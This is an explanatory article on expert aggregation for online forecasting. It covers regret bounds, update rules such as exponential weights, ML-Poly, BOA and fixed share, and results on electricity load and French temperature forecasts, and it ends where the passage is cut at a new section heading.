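# Expert aggregation for online forecasting: combining parallel forecasters with different risk settings, and the record in competitions

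## What is online forecasting with expert aggregation?

In online forecasting, a forecaster issues forecasts in rounds and learns the outcome of each one, which can inform later forecasts. Expert aggregation is a family of methods for combining forecasts from several sources, called "experts", in this setting. The forecaster issues a weighted average of the experts' forecasts and adjusts the weights as each expert builds up a record. An expert can be a statistical model, a copy of that model with different settings, a person or an AI agent, and its forecasts don't have to be accurate.

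Expert aggregation is a natural fit for electricity because grid operators must schedule power stations before they know how much power people will use, and they usually have more than one forecast. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, forecasts hourly demand, or "load", for the next seven days. Woodfin and Billo (2024), in *Board Education*, a briefing for ERCOT's directors, described six such forecasts, with a seventh from an outside vendor soon to be added. Two came from the operator's energy management software. The other four came from a single in-house model run with different weather inputs. Two runs each used one weather forecast for the whole state, and two used the most extreme forecast available for each weather zone, one for the next day and the other for four or more days ahead. The runs may nearly coincide on a mild day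 but can differ widely when it is unclear how cold it will get, and the operator still needs one number for each hour.

ERCOT selects one forecast from several. Its *Load* page lists the forecasts from all its models and indicates which one was in use. A 2020 ERCOT rule revision bases the choice on the expected weather and requires operations staff to explain it. One option is the plain average of the six forecasts, which weights them equally regardless of recent accuracy. Unlike selection or plain averaging, expert aggregation weights forecasts by their past accuracy and keeps updating the weights as new results come in.

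### One round at a time

Suppose there are $N$ experts. In round $t$ (one day, or one hour) the following happens:

1. Each expert $i$ issues a forecast $f_{i,t}$.
2. The forecaster chooses weights $w_{1,t},\dots,w_{N,t}$ from what is known so far and issues the aggregate $\hat y_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}f_{i,t}$.
3. The outcome $y_t$ arrives.
4. A loss function $\ell$ scores the aggregate and every expert against the outcome.
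5. The forecaster uses those losses to set the weights for the next round.

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the aggregate is a *convex combination* of the forecasts and always lies between the lowest and the highest. For example, if the experts forecast 90 and 120, no choice of weights will produce 130.

The *loss* measures how bad a forecast was, so lower is better. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, list three common choices: the squared error $(\hat y-y)^2$, the absolute error $|\hat y-y|$, and the absolute error as a fraction of the outcome. In step 4, the forecaster scores all the experts, including any whose weight was zero. It therefore learns in every round how each expert would have done, and an expert that has lost weight can regain it by forecasting well.

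In practice, an operator who forecasts tomorrow's load this morning does not yet know today's, so Brégère's course slides, *Statistical and Sequential Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, build a delay into the protocol. Some experts also don't forecast in every round. Devaine and colleagues worked with models that specialise in, for example, winter days or public holidays, and in each round they divided the weight only among the models that had issued a forecast.

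### Why the benchmark is the best expert

The aggregate's total loss, the obvious measure of its performance, depends mostly on things the forecaster does not control. Brégère points out that almost any mixture will look good if all the experts are good, and will probably look bad if they are all bad. The difficulty of the period also matters, since errors are larger in a summer of erratic storms than in a calm one, however the experts are weighted.

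A benchmark that predicted every outcome perfectly would have no loss, so the gap between it and the aggregate would equal the aggregate's total loss. No method can guarantee that this gap stays small. For example, if a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible forecast is one half every time. Its squared loss is one quarter per toss, so its total loss grows with every toss.

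The theory instead compares the aggregate with the experts it had to work with. Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_{i,t},y_t),$$

the aggregate's total loss minus that of the expert that turned out best. Say that over a year the aggregate piles up a loss of 1,900, one expert 1,850 and another 2,400. The regret is 50, or about 0.14 a day. That is the price of not having known on the first of January which expert to follow. A hard year raises all three totals, and the difference between them may hardly move.

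A forecaster can hope to control regret for any sequence of outcomes, without assuming anything about what generates them. The usual goal is for $R_T/T$ to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows (the next section covers rules that achieve this). Regret can also be negative. If one expert always forecasts heads and another always forecasts tails, each loses about half a point per toss, while an even mixture of the two loses a quarter.

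An aggregate can have small regret even if every expert in the pool forecasts poorly. If they all underestimate the load in a heatwave, for example, an aggregate with zero regret will underestimate it too.

### Why averaging can help at all

The coin example hints that a mixture can beat everything in it. For squared error there is an exact account of when. Drop the round index, let $\hat y=\sum_i w_if_i$, and split each expert's error in two:

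$$f_i-y=(\hat y-y)+(f_i-\hat y).$$

Square both sides, multiply by $w_i$ and add up over the experts. The cross term is $2(\hat y-y)\sum_i w_i(f_i-\hat y)$, and it vanishes because $\hat y$ is the weighted mean of the $f_i$. Rearranged, what remains is

$$(\hat y-y)^2=\sum_i w_i(f_i-y)^2-\sum_i w_i(f_i-\hat y)^2.$$

The loss of an averaged forecast equals the average loss of its members minus the spread of their forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), and called the spread the "ambiguity". Since the spread is never negative, the loss of the averaged forecast is never higher than the average loss of its members. Identical networks have no spread, so averaging a million of them is no better than using one.

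Suppose two experts with equal weights forecast loads of 90 and 120, and the actual load is 100. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, so their average loss is 250. The mean forecast is 105, and each expert is 15 away from it, so the spread (the average squared distance from the mean) is 225. The loss of the mean forecast is therefore $250-225=25$, which matches the direct calculation, $(105-100)^2$, and is lower than the better expert's loss of 100.

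That last result was partly luck. If the load is 130 instead, the squared errors are 1,600 and 100, and the average loss is 850. The spread is still 225, so the average forecast has a squared error of 625. This is better than 850 but much worse than the 100 of the expert who forecast 120. Both forecasts were too low, and averaging cannot cancel an error that all the experts share. This matters for ERCOT's four in-house runs, which differ only in their weather. If the model behind them is wrong about how much power air conditioners draw on a hot day, all four runs will be wrong in the same direction.

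More disagreement between forecasts can make their average worse, although people sometimes read the identity as a reason to seek it out. If the second forecast moves from 120 to 160, with the load back at 100, the spread rises from 225 to 1,225, but the average loss rises from 250 to 1,850 and the loss of the average from 25 to 625. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) raises this objection to the claim that a more diverse crowd must make smaller errors, because the two terms on the right of the identity move together and nobody can raise one and assume the other stays fixed. Krogh and Vedelsby did want their networks to disagree, but only if the individual errors did not grow.

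In this form, the identity holds only for squared loss and the arithmetic mean. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that authors often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They prove counterparts for a range of other losses and conclude that diversity is one side of a trade-off, not something to maximise. For absolute error, the average forecast is still no worse than its members are on average, but with two experts it is better only when the outcome falls between their forecasts. If they forecast 90 and 120 and the load is 100, their average error is 15 and the mean forecast of 105 misses by 5. If the load is 130, their average error is 25 and the mean forecast also misses by 25.

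The best single expert can be a weak benchmark. Suppose one expert is always 10 too low and another is always 20 too high. The better one has a squared loss of 100 every day, but a fixed mixture with two thirds of the weight on the first and one third on the second has a loss of zero. The theory therefore also defines regret against stricter benchmarks. Devaine and colleagues use three benchmarks: the best single expert, the best fixed convex combination, and the best sequence of experts (or of combinations) that switches only a few times. The second is always at least as hard to match as the first, because putting all the weight on one expert is also a convex combination. The third is for changing conditions, where the best expert may become the worst within a year.

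### Two origins

The idea developed twice, once in statistics, where air travel was an early test case. Clements (2017) notes that in 1963 Barnard averaged two forecasts of the monthly miles flown by the world's airline passengers and found a smaller error variance. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, made the approach more general by using each forecast's past errors to set its weight. They objected to the habit of picking the better forecast and discarding the other. The discarded forecast, they argued, "nearly always contains some useful independent information", either because it uses variables that the other ignores or because it assumes a different relationship between the same variables. They cautioned that in the second case the combination might not improve on the better forecast.

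The other line comes from learning theory, with roots in the game theory of the 1950s. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), first circulated in 1989, considers a learner who faces a series of yes-or-no predictions and believes that some algorithm in a pool will do well, but doesn't know which. A master algorithm takes a weighted vote and cuts the weight of the algorithms that erred. If the best of $N$ algorithms makes at most $m$ mistakes, the master makes at most a constant times $(\log N + m)$ on any sequence. Littlestone and Warmuth already had in mind the case where the pool is one algorithm with different parameter values. *Aggregating strategies* (Vovk, 1990) generalised the scheme from counting mistakes to measuring a decision maker's total loss. The standard reference is now *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), which gathers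 these results under the name "prediction with expert advice".

Bates and Granger's weights make sense if past errors are a fair guide to future ones. Methods from learning theory don't need that assumption, but they guarantee only that the combined forecast will do nearly as well as a benchmark.

### Three meanings of "risk setting"

Many of the pools in the following sections consist of one model run under several settings. "Risk setting" is this report's label for what varies. It is not a standard term, and it covers three different choices.

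One is speed of reaction. A model that leans on the last two weeks of data adapts quickly when habits change, and also chases noise. A copy that leans on the last two years does neither. (The learning rate, which fixes how strongly one round's losses move the weights, poses the same dilemma one level up, for the aggregate.)

Another is the quantile that a forecaster predicts. A forecast at the 0.9 quantile is deliberately high, since the load should stay below it nine times in ten. Such an expert forecasts poorly on its own, but it widens the range a convex combination can cover. In the example above, adding an expert at 140 would have allowed the combination to predict a load of 130. Brégère recommends training experts on several quantiles so that the outcome falls between their forecasts, and lists deliberately biased models among the ways to make a pool diverse.

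Risk can also mean attitude to large losses. Suppose one forecaster misses by 10 every day, while another misses by 5 on nine days and by 50 on the tenth. Over the ten days, the second forecaster has a slightly smaller total absolute error (95 against 100) but a much larger total squared error (2,725 against 1,000). An operator for whom one miss of 50 means a blackout will prefer to judge forecasters by squared error, or by a measure that penalizes large misses even more. Averaging forecasts may by itself make large misses less frequent. Devaine and colleagues found that, on their electricity data, large errors were rarer for the aggregates than for the individual experts.

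### Replays and live competitions

That finding comes from a *replay*, a test that runs through recorded data in time order as if the outcomes were still unknown. Devaine and colleagues built their experts from historical data, then tested several aggregation rules on hourly Slovakian and half-hourly French consumption. They reported each rule's score first with the parameter values that worked best in hindsight, which a forecaster could not have known at the time, and then with values that a procedure chose during the replay using only past data.

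Even a careful replay can use information that was not available at the time, which can make the results look too good even if nobody cheats. The researcher may try ten rules and write up the one that did best, or give the models the actual weather when an operator would have had only a forecast. The choice of experts can also depend on knowledge of the test period, as when someone adds a fast-reacting model to a pool after seeing that demand collapsed.

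In a *live competition* the entrants submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, which rules out all of these problems. They can't tune their methods to the outcomes or withdraw a bad week. But a competition covers only one period, often a short one, and with enough entrants somebody will come top partly by chance. Nobody can rerun the competition with one expert left out, so measuring how much the aggregation itself contributed still requires a replay.

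## How are the weights updated, and what is guaranteed?

The classic update rule multiplies each expert's weight, after every round, by a factor that is smaller the larger the expert's loss. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of expert $i$ in round $t$. All $N$ experts start with weight $1/N$, and after each round the forecaster sets

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j} w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}}.$$

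The denominator only makes the new weights sum to one, and $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. After $t$ rounds, each weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, where $L_{i,t}$ is the expert's total loss so far, hence the name *exponential weights*. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the equal-weight average. When $\eta$ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the expert with the lowest total loss.

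### Four rounds by hand

Suppose three experts always forecast 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and $\eta=0.5$.

In round 1 the weights are equal and the aggregate is 0.533. The outcome is 1, so the experts lose 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01. The forecaster multiplies their weights by $e^{-0.32}=0.726$, $e^{-0.125}=0.882$ and $e^{-0.005}=0.995$, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.279, 0.339 and 0.382. The other rounds work the same way.

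| Round | Weights on 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Aggregate | Outcome | Experts' losses | Aggregate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.533 | 1 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.279, 0.339, 0.382 | 0.569 | 1 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.230, 0.339, 0.431 | 0.604 | 0 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.81 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.277, 0.369, 0.354 | 0.559 | 1 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.195 |
| Total | | | | 1.96, 1.00, 0.84 | 0.963 |

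The expert at 0.9 did best, so the regret is $0.963-0.84=0.123$. The theoretical upper bound here is $\ln 3/0.5\approx 2.20$, as explained below. An equal-weight average would have lost 0.938, slightly less than the learned weights, because four rounds are too few for learning to help.

### Why the regret stays small

The proof tracks one number, the sum of the weights before rescaling:

$$W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}},\qquad W_0=N.$$

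In the example it falls from 3 to 2.604, 2.296, 1.864 and finally 1.639. It can't fall too far, because it always includes the best expert's term. If $L^*_T$ is the best expert's total loss, then $W_T\ge e^{-\eta L^*_T}$, and so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \ge\ -\eta L^*_T-\ln N .$$

On the other hand, every loss of the aggregate pushes the sum down. From one round to the next it shrinks by the factor $\sum_i w_{i,t}e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma puts this factor at or below $\exp(-\eta\sum_i w_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}+\eta^2/8)$. If the loss is convex, the aggregate's loss is no larger than the weighted average of the experts' losses. Writing $\hat L_T$ for the aggregate's total loss and adding up the logarithms over $T$ rounds gives

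$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \le\ -\eta \hat L_T+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

Put the two inequalities together and divide by $\eta$:

$$R_T=\hat L_T-L^*_T\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of starting with no idea who is good, and a large $\eta$ makes it small. The second is the price of overreacting, and a small $\eta$ makes that one small. They balance at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where

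$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 365 days and 28 experts the bound is about 24.7, or 0.07 a day, where a day's loss can be as high as 1. Using 280 experts raises the bound by only 30%, to 32.1, so a forecaster can fill the pool with many settings of one model, as the next section describes. The formula for $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance, but a forecaster who doesn't know it can lower $\eta$ as the rounds go by, which worsens the bound by only a constant factor.

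Jun and Ohn (2026) point out in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* that no rule can remove the square root of $T$ from the regret bound for bounded losses in general. To see why, suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, the loss is the absolute error, and each expert guesses heads or tails at random. Any aggregate then has an expected loss of $T/2$. But when $T$ and $N$ are large, the luckiest of the $N$ experts beats $T/2$ by about $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, so the regret is about as large as the bound allows.

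### Losses that allow a constant bound

The square root comes from the term $\eta T/8$, and some losses don't need it. Call a loss *mixable* at rate $\eta$ if, for any set of forecasts and weights, there is a single forecast whose loss is at most

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$$

whatever the outcome. This expression equals $-\frac1\eta\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})$. Summed over the rounds, everything cancels except the first and last values of $W$. The forecaster's total loss is therefore at most $\frac1\eta(\ln N-\ln W_T)$, and the lower bound on $W_T$ gives

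$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta},$$

with no $T$ in it.

Squared error on $[0,1]$ has this property. For $\eta$ up to 0.5, the ordinary weighted average is a good enough forecast, which gives the earlier figure of $\ln 3/0.5$. A slightly different forecast formula works for $\eta$ up to 2 and lowers the bound to $\tfrac12\ln N$. That is 1.67 for 28 experts and 2.82 for 280, however long the forecasting runs. The CRPS, a loss for whole distributions, is also mixable for bounded outcomes, as a later section explains. Absolute error is not mixable, as the coin example shows.

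The decomposition in the previous section helps to explain the difference. The choice among experts matters mainly when they disagree. In that case, averaging their forecasts gives a squared error below the experts' average squared error, but the absolute error is often no lower than their average absolute error.

### How much the bounds are worth

The bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes, but they can be very loose for good experts. If an electricity load is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the best expert misses by 0.02 each day, that expert's total squared loss over a year is 0.146. A regret of 24.7 would be about 170 times that loss. Even the constant bound of 1.67 would allow the aggregate a typical error of 0.07, more than three times the expert's. So if aggregation works well over a single year with good experts, the worst-case bounds don't explain why.

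The bounds also do not help when every expert is bad. They apply to the total over all rounds, so the loss on any single day can still be very large. They assume that the forecaster knows the range of the losses, and the learning rate they recommend is suited to an adversary who picks outcomes to hurt the forecaster. Weather and electricity demand are not adversarial, so that rate can be far too low for them.

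### Competing with the best mixture

So far the benchmark has been a single expert. In the earlier example, one expert is always 10 too low and another is always 20 too high. Exponential weights do not converge to the mixture that is always right, because the second expert loses four times as much as the first. Its weight shrinks toward zero, and the aggregate ends up 10 too low.

The remedy is the *gradient trick*. A convex function lies above its tangents. If $\hat y_t$ is the aggregate and $\hat y^q_t=\sum_i q_if_{i,t}$ is the forecast of some fixed mixture $q$, then

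$$\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\ell(\hat y^q_t,y_t)\ \le\ \ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)\,(\hat y_t-\hat y^q_t),$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss at the aggregate's own forecast. The forecaster now replaces each expert's real loss with the pseudo-loss $\ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)f_{i,t}$, which for squared error is $2(\hat y_t-y_t)f_{i,t}$, and runs the same update as before. A mixture's pseudo-loss is just the weighted average of its members' pseudo-losses, so no mixture can do better on this scale than the best single expert. Low regret against every expert in pseudo-loss therefore means low regret against every fixed mixture in real loss.

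Brégère explains that the experts with the lowest forecasts gain weight if the aggregate was too high, and those with the highest gain weight if it was too low. In the two-expert case, with equal starting weights and $\eta=0.001$, the aggregate is 5 too high on the first day, so weight moves to the low expert. The updates get smaller as the error shrinks. After ten days the aggregate is off by about 0.02, while the aggregate from plain exponential weights with the same $\eta$ is off by 8.6 and its error is growing.

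Pseudo-losses weaken the guarantee because they can be negative and have a wider range. For forecasts and outcomes in $[0,1]$ under squared error, the regret bound for exponential weights is four times as large as before, about 99 for 28 experts over a year. The pseudo-loss is also linear in the expert's forecast, so the argument from mixability no longer applies. Pseudo-losses can also assign credit in ways that look odd. If the aggregate is 105 and the load is 100, an expert who forecast 50 gains more than one who forecast exactly 100, because the lower forecast would have pulled the aggregate down further.

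### ML-Poly

Exponential weights use one learning rate for everybody, and someone has to choose it. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, give each expert its own rate and compute it from the data. Their rules work with the amount by which an expert beat the weighted average loss of the pool:

$$r_{i,t}=\sum_j w_{j,t}\ell_{j,t}-\ell_{i,t}.$$

ML-Poly is the simplest of them. After each round, for every expert, the forecaster

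1. adds $r_{i,t}$ to a running total $R_{i,t}$, which is the accumulated regret towards that expert;
2. sets $\eta_{i,t}=1/(1+\sum_{s\le t}r_{i,s}^2)$;
3. makes the new weight proportional to $\eta_{i,t}\max(R_{i,t},0)$, or uses equal weights if no total is positive.

An expert whose total is negative gets no weight until its total turns positive. In the example with forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the average loss in round 1 is 0.30, so the totals are −0.34, 0.05 and 0.29. The new weights are 0, 0.157 and 0.843, and the next aggregate is 0.837, compared with 0.569 under exponential weights. In round 3 ML-Poly puts all the weight on the forecast of 0.9, and the outcome is 0. Its total loss over the four rounds is 1.144.

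For losses in $[0,1]$, the regret towards expert $i$ is at most

$$\sqrt{N\,(1+\ln(1+T))\Big(1+\sum_{t}r_{i,t}^2\Big)}.$$

The sum of squares replaces $T$, so the bound is tighter on easy data, where the expert's losses stay close to the pool's average. The bound's main weakness is that it grows with $\sqrt N$. Going from 28 to 280 experts multiplies it by 3.2, compared with 1.3 for a bound that grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Gaillard and colleagues call the dependence on $\sqrt N$ "poor" and present the rule because its proof is short and elegant. Their paper also gives ML-Prod, which multiplies weights instead of using positive parts and has a bound that grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$, apart from lower-order terms.

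With squared error and the gradient trick, $r_{i,t}$ becomes $2(\hat y_t-y_t)(\hat y_t-f_{i,t})$. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) write the rule in this form, drop the separate learning rates, and get an overhead of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

### BOA

Wintenberger introduced Bernstein Online Aggregation in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014). It keeps the exponential and adds a penalty for variability. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, set out an adaptive version. After each round, for every expert, the forecaster

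1. updates the variability, $V_{i,t}=V_{i,t-1}+2.2\,r_{i,t}^2$;
2. sets $\eta_{i,t}=1/\sqrt{V_{i,t}}$ (or zero while $V_{i,t}$ is zero);
3. adds $-r_{i,t}+\eta_{i,t}r_{i,t}^2$ to a running score $S_{i,t}$;
4. makes the new weight proportional to $\eta_{i,t}e^{-\eta_{i,t}S_{i,t}}$.

Lower scores are better. The squared term in step 3 raises an expert's score whether the expert beat the average or fell short of it, so the steadier of two experts with the same total loss tends to get more weight.

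The learning rate in step 4 strengthens this effect, sometimes drastically. In the running example, BOA's weights after round 1 are 0.03, 0.83 and 0.14. The expert at 0.5 gets most of the weight because its loss of 0.25 was close to the average of 0.30, even though the expert at 0.9 had a far smaller loss. The effect fades as rounds accumulate, but the preference for experts near the aggregate matters again in the temperature forecasts below.

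The regret towards expert $i$ has the familiar two terms, roughly $\ln N/\eta_i+\eta_iV_i$. If the learning rate is $\sqrt{\ln N/V_i}$, they add up to something of order $\sqrt{V_i\ln N}$, the rate that makes BOA attractive for large pools. The version above leaves $\ln N$ out of the learning rate, which makes the first term grow with $\ln N$ itself. For 28 or 280 experts that is still a mild penalty. (A smoothed variant of BOA comes up again with the post-COVID electricity competition.)

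Theorists are still refining such bounds. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search (2026)* notes that the bounds for the adaptive ML-Prod can contain factors that grow with $\log\log T$. It also describes recent variants of Squint, a rule that mixes over learning rates as well as experts.

### Do better bounds mean better forecasts?

Pfitzner and colleagues compared four rules on temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. Their eleven experts were the raw and the statistically corrected output of three weather models, plus five quantiles of a corrected ensemble forecast. They ran a separate aggregation for each station and each lead time, from 6 to 84 hours. The root mean squared errors, in degrees Celsius, were:

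| Rule | Real losses | With the gradient trick |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| ML-Prod | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| ML-Poly | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| BOA | 1.26 | 1.24 |

The equal-weight average had an error of 1.41, compared with 1.37 for the best single expert and 1.23 for the best fixed mixture, both chosen in hindsight. Without the gradient trick, plain exponential weights beat two rules with more refined bounds, and ML-Poly did no better than the best expert. With the trick, which makes the best mixture the benchmark instead of the best expert, all four rules came close to that mixture, and the differences between them were almost never statistically significant.

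BOA's weights also beat a simpler online method used by the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models, which first removes each model's recent bias and then weights the models by their recent accuracy. Pfitzner and colleagues applied that method to the same experts and got 1.31. BOA was significantly better for 93% of the combinations of station and lead time.

These rules are easy to try with the R package opera, which Gaillard and Goude document in *Online Prediction by Expert Aggregation*. The package includes ML-Poly, BOA and several others, and by default it uses ML-Poly with squared error and the gradient trick. It can also compute the hindsight benchmarks, so users can see how much a better weighting could have gained.

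### When the best expert changes

All of these rules use the experts' entire past records, so they adapt slowly when conditions change. Suppose expert A beats expert B by 0.2 a day for 200 days, and then B beats A by 0.2 a day. With exponential weights and $\eta=0.5$, B's weight takes another 200 days to catch up with A's.

*Fixed share*, which Herbster and Warmuth proposed in 1998, adds one step. After the exponential update has produced weights $\bar w_{i,t}$, the forecaster takes a small fraction $\sigma$ of the total and divides it equally:

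$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\sigma)\,\bar w_{i,t}+\frac{\sigma}{N}.$$

No weight can now fall below $\sigma/N$. With $\sigma=0.01$, B's weight settles at about 5% during the 200 bad days and rises above one half 24 days after the change. However, the worse expert keeps about 5% of the weight for as long as nothing changes.

The benchmark is now the best sequence of experts with at most $m$ switches. Jun and Ohn give a regret of order $\sqrt{Tm\ln(NT)}$ for bounded losses and $m\ln(NT)$ for mixable losses. If $m$ grows in proportion to $T$, the first is no longer small compared with $T$, and no method can guarantee keeping up when the best expert changes every day.

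### Experts that skip rounds

The literature calls experts that forecast only on some days, such as a holiday model, *sleeping experts*. A forecaster can't score a silent round as zero loss, since that would give weight to experts who avoid the hard days. The usual solution is to pretend that a sleeping expert forecast exactly what the aggregate did:

1. Rescale the weights of the awake experts so that they sum to one, and form the aggregate from those.
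2. When the outcome arrives, charge each awake expert its own loss and each sleeping expert the aggregate's loss.
3. Update all the weights as usual.

A sleeping expert then neither gains nor loses ground on the aggregate. The regret towards it counts only the rounds in which it was awake:

$$R_T(i)=\sum_{t:\ i\text{ awake}}\big(\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\ell_{i,t}\big).$$

Gaillard and colleagues extend this to experts that report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. They count such an expert's loss as $c$ times its own loss plus $1-c$ times the aggregate's. Bounds based on $\sum r_{i,t}^2$ suit this setting well, because rounds in which the expert sleeps ($c = 0$) add nothing to the sum. If a holiday model forecasts on 12 days a year, only those days contribute.

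### Late outcomes and batches

When outcomes arrive late, the simplest answer is to keep the weights frozen and make up all the missing updates afterwards.

A cleaner guarantee comes from running several copies of the rule. If outcomes arrive in batches of $D$, the first copy handles the first item of every batch, the second copy the second item, and so on. No copy ever has to wait for an outcome, but each sees only $T/D$ rounds. The regrets add up to at most

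$$D\sqrt{\frac{T}{2D}\ln N}=\sqrt{\frac{DT}{2}\ln N}.$$

With 28 experts and weekly batches, the bound for a year rises from 24.7 to about 65. For a mixable loss, the bound rises from $\ln N/\eta$ to $D\ln N/\eta$. The forecaster can get the same bounds with a single set of weights by treating each batch as one large round, adding up its losses and dividing the learning rate by $D$. The order of outcomes within a batch then makes no difference. The opera package can handle a day's forecasts as one block in this way.

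### An early test on electricity load

Devaine and colleagues used nearly all of these devices in their 2013 study. Their Slovakian data covered three years and had 35 experts of unknown construction. They reported results only for the hour from 11:00 to 12:00. The French data had 24 experts and half-hourly loads from September 2007 to August 2008. Fifteen experts were variants of one parametric model, eight were variants of a more flexible regression model, and one used similar past days. Many were inactive for part of the year. At noon each day the French forecaster had to issue all 48 forecasts for the next 24 hours.

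The learning rate from the theory turned out to be useless. For France it was of the order of one millionth, and with so small a value the weights hardly moved. The error was 0.724 gigawatts, the same as for the equal-weight average. With the gradient trick and $\eta=2$, chosen in hindsight, it was 0.629. To choose the rate without hindsight, Devaine and colleagues ran copies of each rule with many learning rates and always used the copy with the lowest total loss so far. They had no theorem for this procedure, but it cost little: the French error rose from 0.629 to 0.640. The root mean squared errors with such online tuning were:

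| Method | Slovakia (megawatts) | France (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single expert in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Exponential weights, gradient trick | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share, gradient trick | 28.5 | 0.623 |

The best rule in each country had 11% less error than the plain average in Slovakia and 14% less in France. It also beat the best fixed mixture, which is possible because the rule can change its weights over time. The best single French expert looks worse than the average partly because the experts were active more often in difficult periods. The gradient trick made fixed share slightly worse in Slovakia, although Devaine and colleagues conclude that it always helped.

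In the French pool, equal starting weights give the fifteen near-duplicate variants of one model 62% of the total. Devaine and colleagues tried giving each of the three families a third instead. This lowered the error of plain exponential weights from 0.724 to 0.696, but made almost no difference with the gradient trick.

Delay also affected accuracy. The fixed-share rule with the gradient trick was clearly better than the best fixed mixture between noon and 21:00, soon after the weights were updated, and slightly worse between 6:00 and noon, when they were most out of date.

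The test used past data and was in some respects easier than live forecasting. The French period left out public holidays, the days around them, and two weeks at Christmas, when load is hardest to forecast. The table also compares several rules, and an operator in 2007 would not have known which to pick. Even so, every rule with the gradient trick beat both the plain average and the best fixed mixture in both countries, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice among them.

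### Waking experts at the right moment

Unlike a holiday model, an expert that is useful only during badly forecast cold spells can't be scheduled in advance. In December 2021, nearly all the temperature experts for Chamonix, in the French Alps, were far too warm for about ten days. Only the 10% and 30% quantiles of the ensemble were close, but BOA gave them almost no weight because their forecasts had been too cold for many months. Shortening the memory to 500 days made the weights vary more, but the combined forecast still missed the cold spell.

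Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, put the four extreme quantiles to sleep by default and trained a set of boosted decision trees to wake them. The trees predict the error that BOA would make without those quantiles. Their inputs include how far the experts disagree and how large the experts' errors were at the first lead time that day. If the trees predict that the forecast will be at least 0.5°C too warm, the 10% and 30% quantiles wake up, and if they predict that it will be at least 0.5°C too cold, the 70% and 90% quantiles do. If the trees often wake a quantile at the wrong time, BOA lowers that quantile's weight, as it would for any poor expert.

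The overall error fell from 1.24 to 1.21°C, compared with 1.23°C for the best fixed mixture. The improvement was significant for 36% of the combinations of station and lead time. The absolute error that 5% of forecasts exceeded fell from 2.53 to 2.46°C, but this drop was significant for only 6% of the combinations. The gain was larger for November and December temperatures within a degree of freezing, when forecasters struggle to tell rain from snow. There the error fell from 1.45 to 1.29°C. At Chamonix, the 48-hour error fell from 1.68 to 1.54°C. At four stations, all in the south, the large errors did not tend to shrink.

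Pfitzner and colleagues tuned the trees and the threshold on data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period. The tuning used no test outcomes, but it weakens the replay a little because a forecaster in 2020 could not have had those settings.

Pfitzner and colleagues also tried fixed share and found that it added noise. It suits lasting changes, but a biased quantile is typically right for only a few days at a time. To see what limited the method, they computed the error in two ideal cases. It would have fallen to 1.08°C if the trees had woken the experts at exactly the right times, and to 0.89°C if the experts had made no error whenever the trees woke them. They take this as a sign that better specialists would help more than better timing. The comparison is uneven, though, because perfect timing leaves the forecasts unchanged, while the second case assumes zero error, which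 no real specialist achieves.

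## Why run one forecaster with several settings in parallel?

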